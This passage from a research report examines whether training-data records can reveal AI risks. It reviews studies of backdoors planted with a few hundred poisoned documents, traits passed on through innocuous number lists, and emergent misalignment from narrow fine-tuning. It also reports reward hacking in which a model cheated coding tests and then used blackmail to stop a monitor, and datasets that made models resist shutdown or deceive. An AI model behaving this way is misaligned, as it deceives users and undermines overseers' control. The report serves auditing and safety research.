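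Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to try to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because it was easy to measure and fairly harmless. The attack did not work with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

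The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. In a corpus of a billion documents, they would be one document in 4 million, and in the 9.7 billion web documents left after the Olmo 3 team removed duplicates, about one in 39 million. They would round to zero in any breakdown by source or subject, and someone who read a million documents chosen at random from the billion would probably miss them all.

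This is hard to reconcile with the Hubble experiments on memorisation, in which models memorised a passage less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. A model may need fewer examples to retain one simple rule than to recall a passage word for word, though that is a guess. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours would need more documents. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

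They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that such backdoors survived clean post-training in models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, which are far smaller than commercial models.

Testing the finished model doesn't easily solve this problem, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. A record could include how much of the corpus came from sites that anyone can edit and how the developer screened it for planted text. Those facts would show how exposed the corpus was to tampering, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

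### Numbers that carry a preference

A planted document is at least visible to a person who opens it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that show no sign of it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed the same basic procedure:

1. Give a copy of a model some trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
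2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists that remain.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before, although the fine-tuning data was all numbers. With 30,000 lists for each animal, students based on Llama 3.1 8B named the teacher's animal almost every time. An animal preference is harmless, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which students acquired attitudes to political figures and misaligned behaviour in the same way.

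The effect normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between the teacher's preference and the numbers it writes is usually meaningless. A network contains accidental connections between unrelated things, so an instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers it writes. Only a student with the same accidental connections can get from those numbers back to owls. If the link were meaningful, for example if a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because people say cats have nine lives, any model that had learned the saying might pick up the preference, and an attentive auditor might notice it.

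They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and the student from it. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have disrupted them and weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in Llama. The explanation also fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. However, a shared starting point may not always be necessary. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered questions on many subjects.

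A line on a data card could have described the synthetic stories about AI in the Alignment Pretraining experiments well enough to warn a reader. No description of the number lists' contents would do that, and a filter for harmful content would pass every list. A reader would need to know which model wrote the lists, what instructions or fine-tuning it had at the time, and whether it shares a starting point with the model that will train on them. The EU summary covers part of this, because a developer must name any commercially available model whose output it used, but the developer does not have to disclose the instructions it gave that model.

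It is unclear how often subliminal learning would happen outside an experiment. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent.

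Hu and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA, by training only the table that converts tokens into numbers for the network, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. But the effect is clearly fragile, since Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, where Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong one.

This risk seems unlikely to arise in pretraining. A developer normally begins pretraining from random weights and updates all of them, so the new model would rarely share a starting point with a teacher model. The risk is more plausible in later stages, when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another model built on the same base.

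### Small datasets with broad effects

A record that stops at pretraining also omits the data behind emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity.

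Studying every document in GPT-4o's pretraining corpus would not have warned an evaluator about the effects of the insecure code, which came later, in fine-tuning. The EU summary covers fine-tuning data but does not report it separately, and fine-tuning datasets can be tiny. Chen and colleagues made some failures more common with sets of only 1,000 examples, selected to get past an automatic safety monitor. If a developer releases a model's weights, somebody else may fine-tune the model, and the original developer cannot record data it never saw.

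Even a copy of the fine-tuning data would not settle what happens. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the same 13 datasets, which included insecure code and bad financial advice. They then tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside each dataset's own. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its score is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). This is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets:

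| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The same data changed one model drastically and barely changed another. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, scored close to zero, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the changes. Some of the differences between models may have other causes. Ministral lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, which may have inflated its score. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the LoRA add-on reached fewer of its components. Each figure also comes from a single training run per dataset.

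The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided the problem while keeping over 90 per cent of the improvement on the intended task. The same dataset could therefore produce a well-behaved or a badly behaved model, depending on when the developer stopped training. Larger models were affected more severely in this study, but Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, so an evaluator can't safely use size to estimate a risk that the data description doesn't show.

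### Rewards and tools

In reinforcement learning, much of the text a model trains on consists of its own attempts, which do not exist until training begins. A developer can list the problems it gave the model, but the list does not show what the model learned to do to get the reward.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. An honest solution would fail, but the model could earn the reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The system prompt hinted at these tricks, and in the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up doing so almost every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated situations, including one test where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

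In other runs, the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its overall misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. The problems and rewards were the same with or without the added statement, so a list of training problems would not distinguish the resulting models. The remedy may not be reliable, since Jose and Stastny cite another team that found no measurable benefit from it in different models.

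They also tried putting the same message into documents. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic articles (some 200 million tokens) that presented this kind of cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view in debate. After reinforcement learning, these models were more misaligned than the ones trained without the articles, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.36. Someone reading the articles might have expected them to work like the prompt instead.

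Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can teach a model a new association but don't easily replace one it already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. That could explain why O'Brien, Young and colleagues had some success with documents about a special mode whose name they had invented.

A developer's reactions during training can matter as much as its initial plan. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives the example of a developer who notices alarming reasoning and trains the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to hide the problem. Apollo Research therefore warns that analysing all of a model's training data could still create "a false sense of security". It wants developers to record each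 intervention and what prompted it, and it intends to conduct training-run assessments itself.

Some of the risk also depends on what people build around the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, points out that one model can underpin many systems with different risks. For example, a developer might filter hazardous biology out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, but a search engine connected to the model could still supply it. The model's data record would be the same with or without the search engine.

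### Can anyone predict these effects before training?

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer. Their method looks for a dataset's hidden effects by running the data through a model without training on it. They record the activations at each example's last token in every layer and average them over the dataset. They then ask the model a test question, such as who its favourite leader is. While it answers, they change the activation *a* at each layer to *a* + *αh*, where *h* is the dataset's average for that layer and *α* sets the strength. If the answers shift towards Ronald Reagan, the method predicts that fine-tuning on the dataset would shift them the same way.

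The team tested this on datasets that people and language models had screened for any visible connection to the preference. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named each target:

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
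| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are impressive because a keyword search and a language model that read the data both found nothing. The method predicted the right direction for Reagan but badly underestimated the effect, and it predicted the wrong direction for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the model stop naming New York, which suggests that something other than the hidden preference caused the model to stop.

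Wang and colleagues also tried to predict safety problems. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75 per cent of test prompts before fine-tuning and 45.4 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code, close to the predicted 44.85 per cent. Fine-tuning on secure code led to a higher rate, 47.85 per cent, compared with a predicted 45.05 per cent. Few readers of a data card would have expected secure code to have the larger effect.

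The method needs little computing. The panda prediction took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. But the team tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, and a forecaster who did not yet know the outcome would have no sure way to choose one. The forecaster must also know what to check for, and someone worried about political bias might never think to check for pandas. Every example in these datasets also came from a biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect mixtures with ordinary data to be harder.

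Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the data, then have the model put that instruction into words, so no one has to guess the trait. On number lists from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, this method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, an outside model, ran its own search using examples from the data and a score for each guess, and never identified the animal. The lists therefore contain a trace of the trait, but only the search that used the model that wrote them found it.

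Both methods require the data themselves and access to a model's internals, so an evaluator with only a data record could use neither. For this reason, Chen and colleagues could not apply Wang and colleagues' method to the proprietary models in their forecasting study. Developers have the data and the access, so they could run such tests before each stage of post-training and add the results to the record. Pretraining is more difficult because the new model starts with random weights and has learned nothing for the tests to detect. A developer could test an older model instead, but it might not respond to the data in the same way.

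## How can anyone check that a record is true?

A developer can get a data record wrong by listing data it did not train on or by omitting data it did. Shen and colleagues describe these errors with the statistical terms precision and recall. A record has high precision if the developer used everything it lists, and high recall if it lists everything the developer used.

A developer can have reasons to list data it didn't use. It could overstate how much safety text the model was trained on, or name a licensed archive to suggest that its books came from there. An inspector can check a listing by looking for the named item in the training files. Omissions are harder to detect because the inspector has no named item to look for, and the corpus is too big to read.

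Any check compares two of three things: the record, the files and the trained model. Outsiders normally have the record and some access to the model, which is why much of the research involves looking for traces of the training data in the model's behaviour.

### Looking for traces in the model

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. It usually relies on the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts each token. Models tend to have a slightly lower loss on text they trained on, but they also have a low loss on text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice, so a low loss alone is weak evidence. An early method called Zlib corrects for this by comparing the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

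Several of these methods often barely beat guessing when researchers compare texts of the same age and kind, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). The methods had seemed to work well in earlier tests, with AUROC scores of about 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. Those tests compared old Wikipedia articles, which the models had trained on, with articles written after the models' training. Old and new articles differ in subject and wording, so a method can separate them without detecting anything about training.

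One reason is that a model may be trained on a given web page only once or a few times, which leaves a faint trace. Another is that the line between seen and unseen text is unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data.

Hayes and colleagues examined whether LiRA, a test that takes far more compute, would do better. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so about half of the models are trained on any given document. The tester then compares the loss on that document between the models trained on it and the rest, and checks which group the target model's loss resembles. The team trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in each test.

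Under typical training conditions, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model. The test worked better when a model had trained on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Of the 1,000 documents that the test most confidently placed in one model's training data, 287 had not been there. Picking documents at random would have produced about 500 errors, so the test did better than chance, but many individual results could change with the order of the training data.

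Few outsiders could afford to train even one reference model for a frontier system. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still identifies training these models as the main obstacle to routine audits.

The most careful comparison of cheaper methods comes from Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*. They tested 18 methods on Olmo 2, whose corpus is public, and matched the training texts and unseen texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. As a check, they trained a classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone, and it did no better than chance. The best methods scored 0.68 overall, and one of them was Zlib, among the oldest and simplest. Results depended heavily on the kind of text. These are averages over the more effective methods:

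| Text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Java code | 0.64 |
| Schoolroom mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.88 |

The number of copies in the training data does not explain the high score for mathematics problems. Membership inference may still be useful for checking whether a developer trained on a set of problems like these. It seems unable to show whether a developer removed virology papers, because the methods did no better than chance on academic text.

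When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, the scores rose or fell by up to 0.42. An auditor who picks slightly unsuitable comparison texts could therefore get a confident wrong answer in either direction. Many of the methods also need the probability that the model gives each token. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that closed commercial models do not disclose these probabilities.

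### False accusations

The most important number in court is a test's false-positive rate, which is how often it flags a text as training data when the developer did not use it. An average score such as AUC does not show this rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should judge a test by how many training texts it flags while wrongly flagging no more than about one unseen text in 1,000. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

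Suppose a test correctly flags 60 per cent of the books a developer trained on, which is a generous figure, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. A publisher runs it on 10,000 books, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 60 of the used books and 495 of the others, so about nine in ten flagged books were never used. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that positive results from LiRA, one such test, became substantially less reliable when few of the tested texts were training texts and the models generalised well. It recommends using the scores to rank texts for further investigation.

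The tests also tend to wrongly flag items that closely resemble the training data. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical auditor who presents such a test to a jury as evidence against a company. The company discredits the auditor by running the test on close neighbours of the training items and showing the jury the false positives.

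A better test would not necessarily solve this. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the company can put a limit on the test's false-positive rate for a commercial model. An outsider would have to know how the same model would behave if the developer had left the text out, which means knowing the rest of the corpus and retraining the model. Comparing the text with newer texts is unreliable because they differ in date. An author's unpublished drafts are also an unreliable comparison for a published article, because a model may find the article easy to predict after training on other pages that discuss or quote it.

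Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of proof, including two that owners must plan before publication. A news site could put a random nine-digit number in each article, then check how the model ranks that number among all the alternatives. If the model had never trained on the number, the chance of finding it among the top *k* of *N* possibilities would be at most *k*/*N*. With a billion possibilities, the chance of it ranking in the top 1,000 would be at most one in a million. Owners can also add a statistical watermark to their text. A developer might remove either kind of mark when cleaning the data.

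The third proof is to make the model reproduce a long passage, as the New York Times did with GPT-4. This is persuasive when it works, but a failure doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on the passage, as the case against Meta showed. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that membership inference cannot establish a copyright claim on its own.

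### Testing a whole collection

Someone who owns thousands of texts can combine weak evidence from each one to test whether a model was trained on them. In dataset inference, an auditor computes membership scores for the suspect texts and for similar texts that the developer cannot have used, then tests whether the averages differ. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a blogger who gives an arbitrator her published posts as the suspect set and her unpublished posts for comparison.

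If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.6 means that the two groups' average scores differ by about 0.36 standard deviations. A difference this small is almost useless for judging a single post. But with 1,000 independent posts in each group, the uncertainty in the difference falls to about 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is then eight times its uncertainty, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

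The same arithmetic also magnifies irrelevant differences. If the unpublished posts are slightly less polished and that alone shifts their scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the test will give a statistically significant result against an innocent developer, and more data would make this false result look stronger.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to replace real comparison data with generated data. They also estimate what fraction of a collection the developer used, which could matter for fair use. For one image model, the estimated fraction was off by about 6 percentage points on average, and the analysis took 42.5 minutes on a single processor, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train one reference model. But they tested only image generators. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports a method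 for language models that requires only submitting queries, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection.

All these tests start with a text or collection that somebody already suspects was left out of the record. They can show that a newspaper was left out if its owner comes forward, but they cannot list everything that is missing.

### Proof from the training run

Developers have a kind of evidence that outsiders lack, the intermediate versions of the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a protocol that uses them to check a developer's account of a training run:

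1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order.
3. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at regular intervals.
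4. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms the starting weights and the order.
6. For a sample of documents, the verifier measures memorisation at nearby checkpoints. This is the average loss on text kept out of training minus the loss on the document. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, then slowly fade.
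7. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints. It retrains the model over suspicious stretches to see if it reaches nearly the same weights.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, warns that a developer could train a model on a private collection before training it on the approved one. The protocol's fixed starting weights close this loophole, because the developer could not present the partly trained model as a random starting point.

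The tests in steps 5 and 6 use 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training when the verifier samples 1 per cent of the documents, not counting retraining. Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a model with 124 million parameters trained on 8.8 billion tokens of text, and confirmed the pattern of memorisation in existing models with up to 1 billion parameters.

The protocol was good at detecting false listings. When the team claimed to have trained on documents that they had skipped, the model's memorisation of those documents did not jump as expected. The test could detect this even when they had skipped only a small share.

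Undeclared data are harder to detect. The team secretly added web text to one stretch of training in some runs and a smaller amount of code in others. The memorisation test missed both, because the verifier had none of the added documents to test. The additions did cause a suspicious jump in the weights, and retraining the stretch without them produced clearly different weights. But a developer could hide the jump by skipping a declared document for each undeclared one it added.

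The verifier would then have to pick stretches at random and retrain them. If the developer had added data to half of the stretches, retraining five would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it had added data to one stretch in 1,000, the chance would be 0.5 per cent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol misses small additions, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist before training.

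Handing over the data and weights is a lot to ask of a company. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal by Shavit, would avoid this by giving the verifier only hashes of the files. The developer would load the matching files onto a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster would run the checks and release only the result. Both sides would need to inspect the cluster, and its hardware would need to be able to reproduce parts of the training run.

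### Fingerprints and sealed hardware

A much easier precaution is for a developer to deposit hashes of its training files with a regulator before training begins. If a file is later changed, it will no longer match its hash. If OpenAI had deposited hashes of Books1 and Books2, nobody could have substituted other files undetected, but a court still could not have read the deleted books.

A list of 10,000 hashes can show that the developer had those 10,000 files, but not that it had no others or that it trained on all of them. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose has the same limit. Hashes also match only exact copies, so an author could not find her novel by comparing its hash with the list if the developer's copy had one extra space.

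Hardware attestation goes further by tying the fingerprints to the training itself. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement identifying the code. If a whole training run took place in such an environment, the statement could also cover the hashes of the input files, the starting weights and the finished model. A regulator could then rule out undeclared files in that run, if the code accepted no other input and the hardware was secure. Shen and colleagues list large-scale training in these environments as a topic for further research, along with speeding up cryptographic proofs that every training step used only the declared data. Choi and colleagues had considered such proofs too slow to be practical.

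Even perfect attestation would not show where the files came from. A processor can certify that a model trained on a file called "licensed-books", but not that anyone licensed the books. A regulator would also have to confirm that the company's customers are using the certified model and not a version the company trained further elsewhere.

### Opening the files

To check where the data came from, someone has to look at the files. An inspector with access to the whole corpus could draw documents at random and ask the developer to trace each one to a declared source. A short calculation gives the number of documents needed.

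If an undeclared source makes up a share *p* of the documents, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of its documents therefore requires about 3/*p* draws.

| Undeclared source | Random documents needed |
|---|---|
| 1% of the corpus | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 250 documents in a billion | 12 million |

At two minutes per document, one person could read 3,000 documents in 100 hours. Reading 12 million would take 400,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. In the experiments on poisoned data, 250 documents, the number in the last row, were enough to plant a backdoor.

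An inspector who draws a document must also recognise that something is wrong with it. If she notices only one in ten of the undeclared documents she draws, she needs ten times as many draws, or 30,000 for a source that makes up 0.1 per cent of the corpus. A program could read faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would raise about 12,000 false alarms in a sample of 12 million. That sample would contain only about three of the planted documents.

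A pirated novel reads the same as a licensed one, so the inspector has to trace where the text came from. If the developer says it came from Common Crawl, she can look for the page in the public archive. If the developer says a publisher supplied it, she can ask to see the contract. A planted web page would pass this check, because the developer did collect it from the web and may not know that anything is wrong with it.

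The inspector should also sample from the text as the model received it. In the invented corpus used earlier, books were 5 per cent of the stored tokens but 25 per cent of the training run. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one passage from a book, she would need about 60 random passages from the stored files, but only about 11 from the run.

Code and logs can reveal larger omissions without anyone reading the training text. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators inspect the source code that processes the data. The training code would also show which folders it loads and how heavily it samples each one. Multiplying the number of training steps by the number of tokens per step gives the total amount of training text. If the total is 2 trillion tokens and the declared sources account for only 1.9 trillion, the developer would need to explain where the other 100 billion came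 from.

None of this helps if the developer shows the inspector the wrong files. Random sampling can reveal that a record misdescribes a corpus, but only attestation, or a test like the one Choi and colleagues designed, can show that the model was trained on that corpus. A thorough inspection would need random sampling and one of these other two methods.

### Who would check?

Supporters of data records often compare them to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues looked at how well those labels are checked in the United States, and the history is discouraging. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later abandoned random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA secured only two court injunctions over misleading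 labels.

Some of the errors behind the 48 per cent figure may have been innocent, and the figure doesn't predict how AI companies would behave. It is more worrying that food is much easier to check than a training corpus. A laboratory can buy a tin in a shop and measure the vitamin C, and the agencies employ many scientists who know how. A chatbot subscription doesn't let anyone measure the corpus behind the model, and Shen and colleagues write that government agencies have few if any AI experts.

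Competitors help police marketing in the food industry. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over how it marketed a rival drink. AI companies have similar motives to expose each other, but they cannot see each other's data. People inside the supply chain may be better able to spot false records. Shen and colleagues expect complaints from data workers and vendors to help, since they would know if a company had misreported how it collected its data or what it paid.

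A truthful record may still change little. US mortgage lenders have to give borrowers disclosures on as many as 50 forms, which is too much for most people to absorb the risks, and Shen and colleagues write that the forms do not curb predatory lending. When food companies had to label sesame as an allergen, more of them began to list it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for listing too much than too little.

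AI developers can protect themselves in a similar way. Google's summary under California's disclosure law covers all its generative AI services and says datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". No inspector could prove that sentence false. A regulator who wants records that anyone can check would have to require definite statements, such as a named source and a number of tokens.

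Most of this evidence concerns consumers, who have little time and often no better product to switch to. It is a weaker guide to what a regulator could do with the same information, because a regulator can ask further questions and order changes. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for specialists such as journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else.

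### Cost and secrecy

Governments could combine four main designs, which differ in cost, how much the developer has to reveal, and which errors they are likely to expose.

| Design | Cost | What the developer reveals | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Low | Broad categories and some names, to everyone | Those that an insider, data supplier or rights holder happens to recognise |
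| Confidential filing | Low to moderate | Detailed methods and amounts, to officials | Contradictions with the public summary or with later evidence |
| Searchable index | Moderate to high | Whether the corpus contains a particular text, to anyone allowed to search | Omissions that somebody thinks to search for |
| On-site inspection | High | Nearly everything, to a few people on the premises | Larger omissions and false listings |

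A confidential filing takes little work because it relies on the developer to tell the truth. It is more useful if officials later inspect the files, or if the developer has deposited hashes that would reveal later changes to the records.

A searchable index is the only one of these designs that lets authors check whether a given text is in the training data. It also lets thousands of people search for whatever they suspect is there, which partly solves the problem of not knowing what to look for. The technology already exists. Shi and colleagues used a tool called infini-gram to index the full training corpus of each Olmo 2 model and count how many 13-token sequences from a candidate text appeared there. A commercial developer would worry that rivals could reconstruct its sources with millions of searches, but it could limit the number of searches and require users to identify themselves.

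A search of the index can also fail to find a text that was used in training. A developer could rewrite texts before training so that a search for their original wording fails, or leave a source out of the index. Extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text, provides a check. If a model recites three pages of a novel and a search of the index finds no trace of them, the developer needs to explain why.

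On-site inspection costs the most per developer, but a regulator would not have to inspect every developer. Choi and colleagues assume that a dishonest developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it. Suppose that hiding a source would save a company €10 million, and that each year a regulator inspects one developer in ten and finds half of such omissions when it inspects. The company then has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so with a penalty of more than €200 million, it would expect to lose more than it saved by lying. No penalty would deter an omission too small for any inspector to find.

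## What do auditors learn from the data, and what only from the model?

Suppose an inspector has confirmed every line of a data record. A regulator could reasonably ask whether auditors still need access to the model. The argument that they don't has three premises:

1. The training data largely determine the risk.
2. The record describes those data completely and truthfully.
3. A reader can infer the risk from the record.

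The eight models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned on identical datasets behaved very differently, which suggests that the data don't largely determine a model's risk and that an auditor can't ignore the developer's other choices. To confirm that a data record is complete, an auditor needs the files and evidence from the training run, which is much of the access the record was supposed to replace. To infer a risk from the data, an auditor needs a forecasting method that has been tested on models whose behaviour is known.

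All three premises can hold when an auditor asks whether a developer trained on a particular novel, because that is a fact about the data. They are much harder to defend together when the auditor wants to know whether a model will deceive its users.

### Can experts predict behaviour from data?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert readers can make this inference. They built a system that searches for fine-tuning datasets of about 150 prompts and responses that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The system fine-tunes a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each candidate dataset, then tests the model for a target behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. It favours datasets that look natural and whose effect other AI models fail to guess.

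The search produced 6,575 datasets across eight behaviours. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Machine learning researchers then read a selection of 64 datasets and chose from a list of eight behaviours the one they expected each dataset to cause. They could open all 150 examples. Many datasets caused several of these behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 86 per cent of the time, partly because it often answered that the model would resist shutdown, a behaviour that two-thirds of the datasets caused.

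Experts would probably do better on ordinary data, since the search favoured effects that are hard to predict. But unlike readers of a data card, these experts had the complete dataset and a list of possible answers.

The same study gives some support to the premise that data determine behaviour. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on each dataset, 72 per cent of the datasets had their effect on all five. Of the datasets whose effect none of three AI readers had identified, 53 per cent had it on all five. An effect can therefore depend mainly on the data and still be missed by readers.

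Developers have the same difficulty with their own data. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which was discovered after deployment. Anthropic presumably had every example in the dataset, but the data looked like ordinary post-training material.

Access to the model can help auditors predict effects that readers of the data miss. The method of Wang and colleagues, which runs data through a model without training it on them, needs very few examples, at least when they all come from a biased source. Given four of the 8,747 examples that taught a model to favour Ronald Reagan, it predicted that his share of the answers would rise. The predicted rise was only about 6 percentage points, far less than the actual increase.

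### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues set out which audit methods are possible with each kind of access. A condensed version:

| What the auditor wants to do | Prompts only (black-box) | Full access to the model (white-box) | Data and documents only (outside-the-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use the model's internal calculations to find prompts that defeat its safeguards | No | Yes | No |
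| Study the mechanisms behind a behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluate the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the developer's methods | No | No | Yes |

An auditor who has only the data and documents cannot test the model. Model access and data access provide almost entirely different information, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

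*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because prompting a system gives an auditor concrete evidence about that specific system, while a data record describes only what went into it. Prompting can be necessary without being enough, however, and in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, Casper and colleagues point out how much it leaves unclear. For example, an auditor may be unable to study the model separately from the filters around it, and so may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

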